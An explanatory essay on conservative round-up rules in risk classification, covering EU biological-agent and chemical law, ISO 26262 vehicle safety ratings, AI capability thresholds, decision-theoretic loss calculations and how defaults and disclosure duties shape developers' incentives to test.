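# How conservative rounding rules in risk classification change incentives to measure

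## What is a round-up rule?

Suppose a laboratory studies a newly isolated bacterium and the results fit two risk classes equally well. One class is for organisms that cause disease but are unlikely to spread to the community, and the other is for organisms that cause severe disease and may spread. Under EU law on biological agents at work, the laboratory must place the bacterium in the more dangerous class and handle it accordingly.

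A round-up rule puts a case in the stricter of two classes when the evidence does not settle which one it belongs in. Legislators, standards bodies and companies have written such rules for microbes, cars and AI models. For microbes, Article 18(3) of the European Parliament and Council's *Directive 2000/54/EC* (2000) puts an agent that "cannot be classified clearly" in "the highest risk group among the alternatives". Because a round-up rule determines what happens to doubtful cases, it also partly determines what anyone gains or loses by running a test.

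### Tiers, errors and unclear tests

A tier is one level of an ordered risk classification, with its own obligations. The directive has four, which it calls risk groups. Group 1 holds agents unlikely to cause human disease, and group 4 holds agents that cause severe disease, may spread readily and usually have no effective treatment. Work with an agent from groups 2, 3 or 4 must take place in areas built to at least the containment level of the same number. *Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos et al., 2025) recommends a similar structure for advanced AI. It stresses that tiers specify the response in advance, so people have to decide how much risk they will accept before they know which tier each product will fall into.

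The developer is whoever makes or uses the thing being classified and carries the obligations, such as a carmaker, a chemical importer, a laboratory or an AI company. The tier cost is what it costs a developer to be placed in the stricter tier instead of the milder one, including equipment, staff, delay and lost sales.

A classifier raises a false alarm when it places a safe case in the strict tier, and somebody pays the tier cost unnecessarily. The opposite mistake, a miss, places a hazardous case in the mild tier and leaves people without protection they needed.

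Tests reduce both mistakes but don't eliminate them. Suppose a regulator sets the threshold at a score of 50 and the test is accurate to within 10 points. A score of 80 shows that the case has crossed the threshold, and a score of 20 rules that out. A score of 45 is an ambiguous result, meaning that it neither shows nor rules out that the case has crossed the threshold. A decisive test is one that seldom gives an ambiguous result. If the same test were accurate to within 2 points, only scores between 48 and 52 would be ambiguous.

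Suppose a hundred cases are tested, twenty results are ambiguous, and five of those twenty cases are hazardous. A classifier who puts all twenty in the mild tier makes five misses. One who follows a round-up rule makes no misses but raises fifteen false alarms. Rounding up triples the number of mistakes among these twenty cases, but it may still be an excellent trade if a miss does far more damage than a false alarm. Only a better test could reduce the number of ambiguous cases.

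### Nobody tested, or nobody could tell

"The evidence does not settle it" can mean that nobody has tested, or that somebody tested and got no clear answer. Rules often fail to distinguish these situations. The untested default is the tier that applies when nobody has tested, and whoever writes the rule can set it separately from the treatment of ambiguous results.

Someone classifying an untested case knows only what is true of that kind of case in general, such as how often viruses found in people turn out to cause disease. An ambiguous result adds information that can raise or lower the estimated risk. For example, a score of 45 is worrying if most cases of that kind score 10, but mildly reassuring if most score 80.

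A developer decides whether to test, but only partly controls whether the result is clear. How a rule treats untested and ambiguous cases therefore affects the incentive to test, and rules that sound equally cautious can differ in this effect. If untested cases stay in the mild tier while ambiguous ones move up, testing risks moving a case to a higher tier. If both move up, an untested case is already in the higher tier, so testing can lower its tier but not raise it.

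The biological agents directive has two rules for agents missing from its official list. In general, they are "not implicitly classified in group 1", so absence from the list does not count as a finding of safety. The rule for viruses is stricter. Member states must put any virus that has been isolated in humans but not yet assessed for the list in group 2 or higher, unless they have proof that it is unlikely to cause human disease. *Commission Directive (EU) 2019/1833* (2019) replaced the list and kept both rules.

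Together, these rules mean that an unassessed human virus can be in group 2, while the same virus must go to group 3 after a study that leaves both groups open. Such a study can therefore leave a laboratory with more obligations than no study would. Article 16(3) narrows this gap by requiring containment level 3 or above for work with agents that nobody has been able to assess conclusively, if the planned use might involve a serious health risk for workers. The gap remains for viruses when there is no particular reason to suspect such a risk.

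### From car brakes to chemical labels

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Its third part, ISO's *Road vehicles — Functional safety* (2018), covers the concept phase, when engineers list what could go wrong. They rate each hazardous event on three scales: severity (S), how badly people could be hurt; exposure (E), how often the relevant driving situation arises; and controllability (C), how likely a driver or bystander is to avert the harm. Together the ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D, where D requires the most rigorous development. Schranner, Abassi Misheni and Warnecke (2020), in *Deriving a representative variant for the functional safety development*, quote the instruction that engineers must pick the higher rating "whenever there is a reasonable doubt" about one of the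 three.

Engineers apply the instruction to each scale separately, so the effects of modest doubts add up. An event rated S2, E3 and C2 is ASIL A, the lowest level. If engineers raise each rating by one step, the event becomes S3, E4 and C3, which is ASIL D, the highest level.

Schranner and colleagues see the rule as compensating for a weakness in the standard, which gives no truly objective rating method and relies on expert judgment. Two engineers may rate the same event differently, and so may one engineer on two occasions. The wording also does not distinguish between the two situations described above, since reasonable doubt can come from either missing or conflicting data.

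Under a related provision of the standard, when engineers combine several similar safety goals into one, the combined goal takes the highest ASIL among them. Schranner and colleagues build on this provision to develop a labour-saving method for manufacturers with many variants of a vehicle. The manufacturer works out which variant is potentially the most dangerous, performs the full hazard analysis on that one, and develops the safety measures for all variants to that variant's rating. Rounding up deliberately replaces much of the analysis, which is sensible because each further analysis costs money and the stricter design covers every variant anyway.

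AI developers face the same choice at a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which a developer's policy calls for stronger safeguards. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) required the company to act "as though the model has surpassed the Capability Threshold" if it could not show that the model was sufficiently far below that threshold. The policy was milder for untested models. A model needed no further testing if it was not "notably more capable" than the last one to undergo full assessment.

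By contrast, missing data generally lead to no classification under the EU's regulation on classification, labelling and packaging (CLP), which determines the hazard warnings a chemical must carry. In its advice to those who propose harmonised classifications, the European Chemicals Agency (ECHA) describes this outcome as "no classification" due to lack of data. The advice covers the hazard classes that ECHA ranks as being of greatest concern, including cancer and damage to reproduction. ECHA recommends that submitters assess all of these classes systematically, but it accepts a lack of data as a reason for leaving one out.

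CLP also does not round up unclear data automatically. When the criteria do not apply directly to the available information, *Article 9*, in reachonline.eu's text of the regulation, requires manufacturers, importers and downstream users to weigh all of it using expert judgement, which may lead to a classification or to none.

Under *Article 40* of CLP, also in reachonline.eu's text, a manufacturer or importer who notifies a substance as hazardous in some classes but not in others must give the reason: "lack of data, inconclusive data", or data that are conclusive but insufficient for classification. Great Britain's version of the law has the same three reasons in its chapter on the *GB notification database* (2020). They correspond to an untested case, an ambiguous result and a clear negative. All three leave the substance without a warning for that hazard, so a buyer who reads only the label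 cannot tell a substance that passed its tests from one that nobody tested. In *Understanding the principles of CLP regulations*, a practical guide for industry, Vincent (2025) lists the assumption that no classification means no hazard among the mistakes to avoid.

Under the EU's biological agents directive, an unassessed human virus starts in group 2, but under EU chemicals law an untested chemical starts with no hazard class. One plausible explanation is that a strict default for every untested property of every chemical on the market would have put warnings on nearly everything.

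### Four features of a rule

Round-up rules differ in what triggers them, how large the step is, who pays, and whether and how anyone can reverse the classification.

What triggers a round-up rule determines who has to produce evidence. Under ISO 26262, the doubt must be reasonable, so an engineer who wants the higher rating needs some grounds for it. Anthropic's 2025 policy started from doubt and required the company to dispel it. Caputo and colleagues propose a numerical trigger, a safety buffer below each threshold within which a system already counts as belonging to the higher tier. They would make the buffer wider in fields with more possible measurement error and for more dangerous tiers. If a developer measured more precisely, a score just below the threshold would therefore be less likely to put its system in the higher tier.

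Within a single classification, some steps up add more duties than others. If an assessment under the biological agents directive finds exposure only to a group 1 agent, with no identifiable health risk, Articles 5 to 17 do not apply. Those articles contain nearly all of the employer's practical duties, so moving from group 1 to group 2 brings most of the law into effect at once. Moving from group 2 to group 3 adds stricter containment to the existing duties and requires the employer to keep a list of exposed workers for at least ten years after exposure ends, or up to forty for some infections that appear long after exposure or have lasting effects. The added duties can also be reduced for particular agents. The typhoid bacterium *Salmonella* Typhi is in group 3, but member states may waive some of the containment measures for it because it does not normally infect people through the air.

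Who pays matters most when the same party also does the classifying. Under the directive, employers must pay for protective clothing and washing facilities and may not pass the cost on to workers. In the car industry, the manufacturer both rates the hazard and pays for the work that rating requires. Schranner and colleagues, citing earlier work, write that higher ASILs demand considerably more rigour, so the industry always has an incentive to choose lower ones, which can make ratings inconsistent. A rule for cases of doubt counters that incentive only if the engineer admits to being in doubt. Some burdens fall on people outside the company, such as when safeguards on an AI model block a user's legitimate question.

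If a case can never leave the strict tier, nobody has a financial reason to study it further. An unassessed virus can leave only with proof that it is unlikely to cause disease in humans, a standard much harder to meet than the one for entering the tier. The directive's rule for weakened strains is less strict. A strain that has lost its known virulence genes need not stay under the containment its parent requires, provided that a risk assessment supports the change. Anthropic also allowed for reversal when it released its model Claude Opus 4 in 2025 under a precautionary designation. It applied the safeguards of a higher tier without having concluded that the model crossed the threshold, and said it might remove or adjust them if further evaluation placed the model below it.

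### Three worries and a hope

Critics of rounding up can raise three objections. It may discourage testing, because a developer who expects an unclear result, and who would stay in the mild tier without a test, may decide not to run one. It can also cause category inflation, in which the strict tier fills with doubtful cases until membership is a poor indicator of hazard. Finally, it can cause alarm fatigue, in which people respond more slowly or weakly to warnings after many false ones.

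On the other hand, a strict default may encourage people to measure. If the strict tier also includes untested products, a developer who believes a product is safe has a reason to pay for the test that would show it. The default then works as what legal scholars call a penalty default, a rule that disadvantages the party best able to supply missing information so that they will supply it.

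## When is rounding up the better decision?

The three worries, discussed later, concern how people react to a round-up rule. This section covers when rounding up would be the right choice if nobody reacted. Suppose that one person classifies every case, counts everybody's losses equally and cannot obtain more evidence.

### The threshold probability

Let F be the loss from a false alarm and M the loss from a miss, with no loss for a correct classification. F includes the tier cost and whatever other people lose through the unnecessary restrictions. If the probability of hazard is p, the strict tier has an expected loss of (1 − p) × F, since it is a mistake only when the case is safe. The mild tier has an expected loss of p × M. The strict tier is therefore better whenever p is above the threshold probability:

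threshold probability = F / (F + M)

If a false alarm causes a loss of 2 units and a miss causes a loss of 100, the threshold probability is 2/102, or about 2%, so the classifier should choose the strict tier even for a case that is 97% likely to be safe. In the earlier example, five of the twenty ambiguous results were hazardous, so p was 25%. Putting all twenty in the strict tier causes a total loss of 15 × 2 = 30 units, compared with 5 × 100 = 500 for the mild tier. At 25%, rounding up is the better choice if a miss is more than three times as bad as a false alarm.

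A weather service can use the same calculation to decide when to issue a warning. *A scoring framework for tiered warnings and multicategorical forecasts* (Taggart, Loveday and Griffiths, 2021) describes a user who can pay a cost C for protection or risk a larger loss L. The user should pay whenever the probability of the event is above C/L. If sandbags cost $200 and a flood would do $10,000 of damage without them, the owner should lay them whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%. This is the same formula, with a false alarm costing $200 and a miss costing $9,800. A miss costs $9,800 rather than $10,000 because even an owner with a perfect forecast would have spent $200 on sandbags.

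This calculation leads to cautious classifications without a separate rule about doubt, because p already reflects doubt and the difference between the two losses puts most doubtful cases in the strict tier. A round-up rule changes the outcome only for doubtful cases below the threshold probability, where the strict tier is the worse choice. At a 1% chance of hazard, for example, the mild tier has an expected loss of 1 unit and the strict tier 1.98.

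A round-up rule can still be a useful shortcut if classifiers estimate probabilities badly and the rule's writers know that misses are far worse than false alarms. It works poorly when the two losses are closer in size. With F at 50 and M at 100, the threshold probability is one third, so many doubtful cases belong in the mild tier.

Officials may also weigh the losses differently from the public they serve. Viscusi and Zeckhauser (2015), in *Regulating Ambiguous Risks*, argue that the US Food and Drug Administration gives too much weight to the harm from drugs it approves compared with the harm from withholding useful ones, partly to avoid blame. Such an agency would use a lower threshold probability than society's losses justify.

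### Choosing among several tiers

With more than two tiers, the size of a mistake matters as well as its direction. Suppose each tier of under-rating causes a loss of u and each tier of over-rating causes a loss of o. Moving a case up one tier reduces the loss by u if its true tier is higher than the current one, and adds o otherwise. The classifier should keep moving the case up until the probability that its true tier is no higher than the current one reaches u/(u + o). The resulting tier is the u/(u + o) quantile of the classifier's probability distribution over tiers.

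For example, suppose a classifier gives a case a 55% chance of belonging in tier 1, 25% in tier 2, 15% in tier 3 and 5% in tier 4. If the loss is 9 units for each tier of under-rating and 1 unit for each tier of over-rating, the best choice is the lowest tier with at least a 90% chance that the true tier is no higher. That is tier 3, because the probability of tier 2 or lower is only 80%, while the probability of tier 3 or lower is 95%.

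| Tier chosen | Expected loss from under-rating | Expected loss from over-rating | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6.30 | 0 | 6.30 |
| 2 | 2.25 | 0.55 | 2.80 |
| 3 | 0.45 | 1.35 | 1.80 |
| 4 | 0 | 2.30 | 2.30 |

Tier 3 is two tiers above the most likely one, so the choice is already very cautious. A rule that assigns the case to the highest tier still possible would choose tier 4 and raise the expected loss. If both kinds of mistake caused the same loss, the classifier would use the median (the 50% quantile) and choose tier 1.

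Taggart and colleagues prove that the quantile rule minimises expected loss for any number of warning categories, provided that the ratio between the two kinds of loss is the same at every boundary. They tested it on two years of rainfall forecasts for 110 places in New South Wales, treating a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm, which makes the 75% quantile the correct choice under the rule. But the official forecasts, which meteorologists edit by hand, scored best with the 66% quantile, which improved their score by 7%. The official probabilities of heavy rain were already too high, so using the 75% quantile added too much caution. The rule works properly only if the probabilities are well calibrated and all the caution comes from the losses.

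### What a test is worth

At a 5% chance of hazard, with F at 2 and M at 100, the expected loss is 5 units for the mild tier and 1.9 for the strict tier. Without a test, the classifier therefore chooses the strict tier. A perfect test would remove the remaining expected loss, so it is worth 1.9 units to society, though not necessarily to the developer.

The value of a test peaks at about 1.96 units when p is about 2%, close to the threshold probability, where the choice between the tiers is hardest. It falls to 1 unit when p is 1% or 50%. At 1%, the mild tier is already a fairly safe choice, and at 50%, even a perfect test would move only half the cases out of the strict tier.

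An imperfect test has value only if some result would change the decision. Suppose p is 5% and a test never gives a false positive but misses half of all hazards. A negative result lowers the probability of hazard to about 2.6%, which is still above the threshold. The case stays in the strict tier whatever the test shows, so the test has no value for this decision even though it is informative. If it missed only a tenth of hazards, a negative result would lower the probability to about 0.5% and move the case to the mild tier. The expected loss would fall from 1.9 to 0.5 units, so the test would be worth 1.4 units.

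Ambiguous results also reduce a test's value. If an otherwise perfect test gives an ambiguous result 40% of the time, regardless of whether there is a hazard, it is worth only 60% of a perfect test's 1.9 units, or 1.14 units. Making the test decisive would therefore be worth 0.76 units to society.

### Harm that nobody can undo

So far the classifier decides once. In practice, evidence may arrive later, and some mistakes are easier to correct than others.

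Suppose a case has a 1% chance of being hazardous, below the 2% threshold, and the mild tier allows an irreversible release into the environment. A study already under way will show within a year whether the case is hazardous. Keeping a safe case in the strict tier for that year loses 0.2 units. Waiting in the strict tier therefore has an expected loss of about 0.2, compared with 1 for choosing the mild tier now and 1.98 for choosing the strict tier permanently. The threshold for a one-year strict placement is lower, so it is the better choice over the mild tier when the chance of hazard is above about 0.2%.

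Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, introduced this reasoning for the development of natural areas. A planner who ignores what people may learn later will underestimate the advantage of preservation, because development can be postponed until more is known but cannot be undone. Economists call the size of this underestimate quasi-option value. Fisher and Hanemann (1985), in *Quasi-Option Value*, point out that the planner should still take an irreversible action if its immediate benefits are large enough.

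The argument also depends on where the information comes from. Fisher and Hanemann give the example of oil off the California coast, where a company may have to drill exploratory wells to find out whether there is enough oil to sell. If people can learn only by going ahead, the case for at least some development is stronger. But biologists can study the medicinal properties of a forest's plants without anyone clearing the forest. A temporary strict risk tier therefore makes most sense when researchers can study the hazard while the restrictions apply. If the restrictions prevent the use that would produce the data, the hazard may stay in the strict tier indefinitely.

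Under the version of the precautionary principle adopted at the 1992 Rio conference, lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone cost-effective measures against serious or irreversible environmental damage. Gollier, Jullien and Treich (2000), in *Scientific progress and irreversibility*, asked whether the prospect of learning more is a reason to be more careful now. In their model, society consumes a possibly toxic good in two periods and learns something about its toxicity from research between them. The damage depends on accumulated consumption.

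Better research has two opposite effects on how much society should consume in the first period. Society can later adapt to the findings, which improves its prospects and gives it less reason to limit consumption now. But adapting also makes future consumption depend more on the findings, and people who worry about an uncertain future will consume less now to prepare for it. Where Gollier and colleagues obtain a clear answer, the second effect is larger only if "prudence" is more than twice risk aversion. If v is the utility of second-period consumption, prudence is −v‴/v″ and measures how strongly people save against future risks. Risk aversion is −v″/v′ and measures how strongly they dislike a gamble.

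For one standard family of utility functions, the condition holds when the coefficient of relative risk aversion is below 1. Estimates of that coefficient range from 0.1 to 100, so the theory does not show whether the prospect of research should lead to more caution or less. In a simulation with a coefficient of 0.5, better information reduced first-period consumption from 10 units to 4, and to less than 2 when society could not remove the accumulated toxic stock faster than it decayed. With a coefficient of 2 and no such constraint, better information increased consumption. Irreversibility is therefore a clearer reason for temporary caution than scientific uncertainty alone.

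### When nobody can estimate the probability

Sometimes a classifier has no sensible way to choose a value for p. Gollier and Treich's *Precautionary principle* lists ambiguity aversion (a dislike of unknown probabilities) among the effects that may justify precaution.

A simple response is a maximin rule, which selects the option whose worst outcome is least bad. With F at 2 and M at 100, the worst outcome is a loss of 2 under the strict tier and 100 under the mild tier. Maximin therefore selects the strict tier whenever anyone can imagine a hazard, however unlikely.

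This rule also gives little guidance when both options could end badly. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, Sunstein (2003) argues that the strongest forms of the precautionary principle are paralysing because every step, including inaction, creates some risk to health or the environment. For example, banning a pesticide may lead farmers to use a worse one. Someone who considers only the worst outcomes must then decide which is worse, ignoring how likely each one is.

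A more moderate version compares the highest expected loss for each tier over a range of probabilities. Suppose experts agree only that the chance of hazard is between 0.5% and 10%. The mild tier's expected loss is highest at 10%, where it is 10, and the strict tier's is highest at 0.5%, where it is 1.99, so the classifier chooses the strict tier. If the range were 0% to 1%, the figures would be 1 and 2, and the classifier would choose the mild tier. In practice, this comes close to comparing the top of the range with the threshold probability. It is a reasonable basis for a round-up rule only if the classifier takes the top of the range once, for the final probability.

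### Caution at every step

Many risk estimates combine several uncertain quantities, and a cautious assessor may take a high value for each. Nichols and Zeckhauser, in *The Perils of Prudence* (1986), accused US agencies of doing this with cancer risks. To estimate the risk from a pollutant, the Environmental Protection Agency had to estimate emissions, human exposure and the risk at each level of exposure. It often assumed that plants ran at full capacity. Its estimates of the greatest individual risk assumed that someone spent their whole life outdoors at the point of highest concentration. It also used results from the most sensitive strain of laboratory animal and counted benign tumours as well as malignant ones.

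Each choice to round up may look sensible by itself, but the effects multiply. If a risk is the product of five independent factors and the assessor doubles the expected value of each, the estimated risk is 32 times its expected value.

Percentiles compound in a similar way. Suppose the five factors are independent and equally uncertain, and each has a lognormal distribution, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. On the logarithmic scale, the 95th percentile of each factor is 1.645 standard deviations above its median, and the five distances add up to 8.22. But the standard deviation of the product is only √5, or about 2.24, times that of a single factor, because high values of some factors tend to offset low values of others. The product of the five 95th percentiles is therefore about 3.68 of its own standard deviations above the median, close to the 99.99th percentile. To get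 the 95th percentile of the product, an assessor would use roughly the 77th percentile of each factor. Raising all three ratings of a car hazard by one step, which moves it from ASIL A to ASIL D, is a version of the same problem.

Uneven exaggeration can also put risks in the wrong order. Nichols and Zeckhauser imagine that substance A is twice as dangerous as substance B, but that assessors overstate A's risk by a factor of two and B's by a factor of ten. B then looks two and a half times as dangerous as A, and a regulator who restricts B first may increase the total harm.

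An alternative to rounding up is to estimate the expected value of the risk and let policymakers decide how much protection to provide. Suppose one chemical carries a yearly cancer risk of 1 in 10,000. Another has a 95% chance of being harmless and a 5% chance of carrying a risk of 1 in 1,000, which averages 1 in 20,000. Someone who compares worst cases will choose the first chemical, doubling their expected cancer risk. Similarly, a classifier who is unsure about p can compare its average value with the threshold probability.

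### The 1994 dispute

A US National Research Council committee later faced the same issue while advising the EPA on hazardous air pollutants. Its members could not agree on how to choose and replace the default assumptions that assessors use when they lack specific data, such as that cancer risk falls in proportion to dose at low doses. The committee's report, *Science and Judgment in Risk Assessment*, therefore included an appendix from each side.

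Finkel (1994) argued in *The Case for "Plausible Conservatism" in Choosing and Altering Defaults* that the EPA should take the assumptions that knowledgeable scientists find plausible and use the one that gives the highest risk estimates. He compared the decision to catching a plane, where a traveller who would rather be ten minutes early than ten minutes late does not plan around a "best estimate" of the journey time.

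Finkel argued more broadly that every single-number estimate involves a judgment about errors. The most likely value gives the best chance of being exactly right, the median balances the chances of overestimating and underestimating, and the mean also accounts for the size of the errors. A conservative estimate gives underestimates extra weight. Under the quantile rule, choosing the 95th percentile means treating each unit of underestimation as 19 times as bad as a unit of overestimation.

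Finkel also had a mathematical answer to the complaint about compounding. Uncertain risks usually have a long upper tail, and a few very high possible values pull the mean far above the median. If the standard error is a factor of 10 in either direction, the mean is 14 times the median and the 90th percentile 19 times. With a factor of 25, the mean almost equals the 95th percentile. He concluded that, when uncertainty is this large, using a high percentile at every step may not overstate the mean risk.

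This answer works only when uncertainty is extreme. In the five-factor example, if each factor has a tenfold standard error, the product of the 95th percentiles is still almost 300 times the mean of the product. It falls below the mean only when each standard error is about 27-fold or more. Compounding is therefore a problem over most of the range, although Finkel is right that replacing the cautious estimate with a median will usually understate the expected harm. Nichols and Zeckhauser recommended the mean, which gives weight to the upper tail without treating it as certain.

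McClellan and North, who took the other side on the committee, argued in the National Academies' *Making Full Use of Scientific Information in Risk Assessment* that assessors should give decision-makers the range of possible risks and their probabilities. Their traveller would learn that the drive normally takes 30 minutes, that there is a 20% chance of a delay of 10 to 30 minutes, and that the chance of needing more than an hour is below 5%. The traveller could then decide how much time to allow. This approach fits the threshold calculation well, because the assessor supplies p and someone accountable for the decision supplies F and M. Finkel also wanted assessors to report uncertainty, but he doubted that they could meaningfully average theories that contradict each other.

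The two sides disagreed less about starting with a cautious default than about when to replace it. McClellan and North accepted such defaults when specific data were missing. Finkel would have kept a default until scientists generally agreed that its replacement was at the cautious end of what was plausible. His opponents thought this standard was too strict and would discourage the research needed to meet it. They cited formaldehyde, for which the default method gave an upper estimate of cancer risk of 1.6% at one part per million. That estimate fell to 0.28% after researchers measured how much of the chemical reached the relevant tissue in rats, and to 0.033% after they measured it in monkeys.

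Finkel expected cautious defaults to encourage research. He believed scientists already put much more effort into testing whether risks were lower than assumed than into testing whether they were higher, and a cautious default would make use of that tendency. He also distinguished the "level" of conservatism, such as the 95th percentile, from the "amount", which is the distance between that percentile and the central estimate. If an agency keeps the level fixed while research narrows the uncertainty, the amount shrinks. The agency can then relax restrictions without becoming more likely to underestimate the risk.

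### Who produces the evidence?

Comparing expected losses cannot settle this disagreement, because the calculation takes the evidence as given, while McClellan, North and Finkel disagreed about what people would do to produce it. At a 5% chance of hazard, a perfect test is worth 1.9 units to society, but the developer may be the only one able to run it and may gain much less from the result, or even lose. Gollier and Treich warn that groups may exploit a lack of scientific evidence to promote their own interests. Gollier and colleagues suggest that the precautionary principle might serve partly as a safeguard against opportunistic decision-makers who know more than the public or whom the public cannot monitor well. Rounding up may therefore be the better decision when the evidence is fixed, but not when someone with a stake in the classification decides whether to test.

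## When does rounding up make testing pay, and when does it make ignorance pay?

Suppose a developer who cares only about money must decide whether to test a new product. The tier cost, K, is 10 (in millions of euros, say). The only available test costs 2 and is vague. It has a 0.3 chance of a clear-low result, a 0.5 chance of an ambiguous one, and a 0.2 chance of a clear-high one. A clear-low result shows that the product belongs in the mild tier. The developer must report the result, and the regulator follows a round-up rule.

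If untested products count as low, a developer who skips the test pays nothing. A developer who tests pays 2 and has a 0.7 chance of being put in the strict tier, which costs 10, so the expected cost is 2 + 0.7 × 10 = 9. Rounding up ambiguous results accounts for 5 of the 9. But even if ambiguous results counted as low, testing would have an expected cost of 4, so the developer would still prefer not to test.

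If untested products count as high, skipping the test costs 10. Testing still costs 9, so the developer tests.

The saving from testing is small, and it disappears if the strict tier becomes cheaper. Suppose K falls to 4 because the developer already has most of the safeguards, like a laboratory that built a high-containment room for earlier work. Testing then costs 2 + 0.7 × 4 = 4.8 and the strict label costs 4, so the developer accepts the label without testing. People are still protected by the strict tier, but nobody learns whether it was needed.

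### The general conditions

Let c be the cost of the test, and let l, a and h be the chances of a clear-low, an ambiguous and a clear-high result. These three chances add up to 1. Under a round-up rule, testing has an expected cost of c + (a + h)K. The developer compares this with 0 if the untested default is mild and with K if it is strict:

mild default: test if c + (a + h)K < 0, which is never true

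strict default: test if c + (a + h)K < K, or more simply c < lK

With a strict default, testing gives the developer a chance l of saving K. The vague test is worth running only if K is above 2/0.3, or about 6.7.

If ambiguous results counted as low, the condition under a strict default would be c < (l + a)K, and the vague test would be worth running whenever K was above 2.5. For tier costs between 2.5 and 6.7, rounding up ambiguous results therefore deters the developer from running the test. Rounding up ambiguous results makes any given test less attractive, even though a strict default for untested products encourages testing.

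Developers also differ in what they expect a test to find. With c at 2 and K at 10, testing is worthwhile for developers who see more than a 20% chance of a clear-low result. The others accept the strict label without testing. Some of their products are probably hazardous and others are safe but hard to measure, so a buyer can't tell from the label alone which kind a product is.

### Penalty defaults

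The legal scholars Ian Ayres and Robert Gertner coined the term "penalty default" in 1989, in work on contracts. Their main example was the English case *Hadley v Baxendale* (1854), recounted in *Information-Forcing Environmental Regulation* (Karkkainen, 2006). A miller sued a shipper for the profits he lost when a replacement crankshaft arrived late. The court held that a customer could recover such losses only by showing that the shipper knew of the special circumstances. Millers would have preferred the opposite rule, but under it a customer with unusually large potential losses could have kept quiet about them and left the shipper with the risk. The court's rule gives that customer a reason to disclose them before signing.

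The miller already knew how much he stood to lose and could have told the shipper at almost no cost, whereas a developer has to pay for the information, which may turn out to be unfavorable. Karkkainen extended the idea to regulation and argued that a harsh default can also induce companies to produce new information. He thought this especially useful when a company lacks the data but is best placed to obtain them. The penalty then has to be larger, and in the model it must exceed c/l, the cost of the test divided by the chance that it helps.

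People can also escape a penalty default by changing what they do. The US National Environmental Policy Act requires federal agencies to write a full impact statement before any action that would significantly affect the environment. Karkkainen describes how agencies learned to avoid this slow, expensive procedure by adding measures that reduce a project's expected impact below "significant". The default improved projects but led to fewer full studies. A developer under a strict untested default has a similar incentive. A redesign that raised the vague test's chance of a clear-low result from 0.3 to 0.5 would be worth 2 units, while under a mild default it would not change the label.

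Many laws have the opposite effect. In *Commons Ignorance*, Wagner argues that environmental laws fail to require companies to assess the harm they may cause, and impose more regulation on those that do. This matches the model's case of a mild default for the untested, where testing costs 9 and not testing costs nothing.

### A vague test or a decisive one

Suppose a decisive test costs 3 and gives clear-low, ambiguous and clear-high results with chances of 0.6, 0.1 and 0.3. With K at 10, the developer's expected costs are as follows.

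| Developer's choice | Ambiguous results count as high | Ambiguous results count as low |
|---|---|---|
| Vague test | 9 | 4 |
| Decisive test | 7 | 6 |
| No test, strict untested default | 10 | 10 |
| No test, mild untested default | 0 | 0 |

If the rule puts untested products in the strict tier, a developer will pick the decisive test when ambiguous results count as high, because it doubles the chance of avoiding that tier compared with the vague test. If ambiguous results count as low, the developer will pick the vague test, which puts the product in the mild tier 80% of the time. The decisive test would do so only 70% of the time, because it finds more hazards.

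Writing V for the vague test and D for the decisive one, the developer prefers the decisive test under a round-up rule if

c<sub>D</sub> − c<sub>V</sub> < (l<sub>D</sub> − l<sub>V</sub>)K

Here the extra cost is 1 and the extra saving is 3. If the rule rounds down, the condition becomes

c<sub>D</sub> − c<sub>V</sub> < (h<sub>V</sub> − h<sub>D</sub>)K

The right-hand side is now −1. A larger tier cost would make the developer even keener on the vague test.

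A regulator therefore faces a trade-off. At a tier cost of 10, rounding up leads to the decisive test instead of the vague one. At a tier cost of 4, rounding up leads to no testing, because even the decisive test would cost 4.6, while accepting the label without testing costs 4. Rounding down at that tier cost would lead to the vague test, at a cost of 2.8.

Rounding up also gives developers a reason to keep testing after an ambiguous result. Suppose the decisive test confirms every clear result of the vague test. Of 50 products with ambiguous results, it would clear 30, show 10 to be hazardous and leave 10 unresolved. A developer with one of these products can pay 3 for a 60% chance of saving 10. If ambiguous results counted as low risk, a developer who paid 3 for another test would get no saving and a 20% chance of losing 10.

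### When developers must report what they find

The model assumes that developers report every result, but a duty to report can affect whether they test at all. *Hidden Testing and Selective Disclosure of Evidence* (Herresthal, 2022) credits Matthews and Postlewaite (1985), among others, with showing that companies can have more reason to gather information when disclosure is voluntary.

This happens because buyers interpret a company's silence differently depending on whether disclosure is mandatory. If the law requires companies to disclose what they know, buyers can assume that a silent company has not tested, and they treat its product as average. If disclosure is voluntary, a silent company may be hiding a bad result, so buyers think less of its product. The company then has a reason to test, hoping for a good result to disclose, and it can withhold a bad one.

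For example, suppose half of all products cause a harm of 10, the other half cause none, and a company's profit falls by one unit for each unit of harm that buyers expect. Half of the companies have tested their products. Under voluntary disclosure, 25 of every 100 companies announce that their product is harmless. Of the 75 that stay silent, 50 never tested and have an average harm of 5, and 25 tested and are hiding a harm of 10. Buyers therefore expect a harm of about 6.7 from a silent company. A company that tests has an even chance of avoiding that loss, so the test is worth about 3.3. Under mandatory disclosure, the test is worth nothing, because an untested company loses 5 and a company that tests has an even chance of losing 0 or 10, which also averages 5.

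In *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, Polinsky and Shavell (2012) analyse a richer version in which companies set their own prices. Testing then has some value to a company even under mandatory disclosure, because the company can adjust its price to what it learns, but testing is always worth more under voluntary disclosure. If demand is linear, the company's gain from testing under mandatory disclosure is exactly half the information's value to society, so companies test too little.

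According to an older argument, voluntary disclosure would reveal everything. If buyers knew that every company had tested, the safest company that hadn't disclosed its results would do so to avoid being taken for average, then the next safest would, and so on. Polinsky and Shavell show that this process stops when some companies have not tested, because companies with bad results can pass as untested.

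Either mandatory or voluntary disclosure can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives buyers everything that companies know, but companies may know less under it. More testing is not always better, though. Shavell (1994), in *Acquisition and Disclosure of Information Prior to Sale*, distinguishes information that raises the value of a thing from mere foreknowledge, and concludes that voluntary disclosure leads people to spend too much on acquiring information. He favours mandatory disclosure for sellers. *Disclosure Rules in Contract Law* finds, however, that mandatory disclosure no longer produces the ideal outcome when owners know more than buyers even before they investigate.

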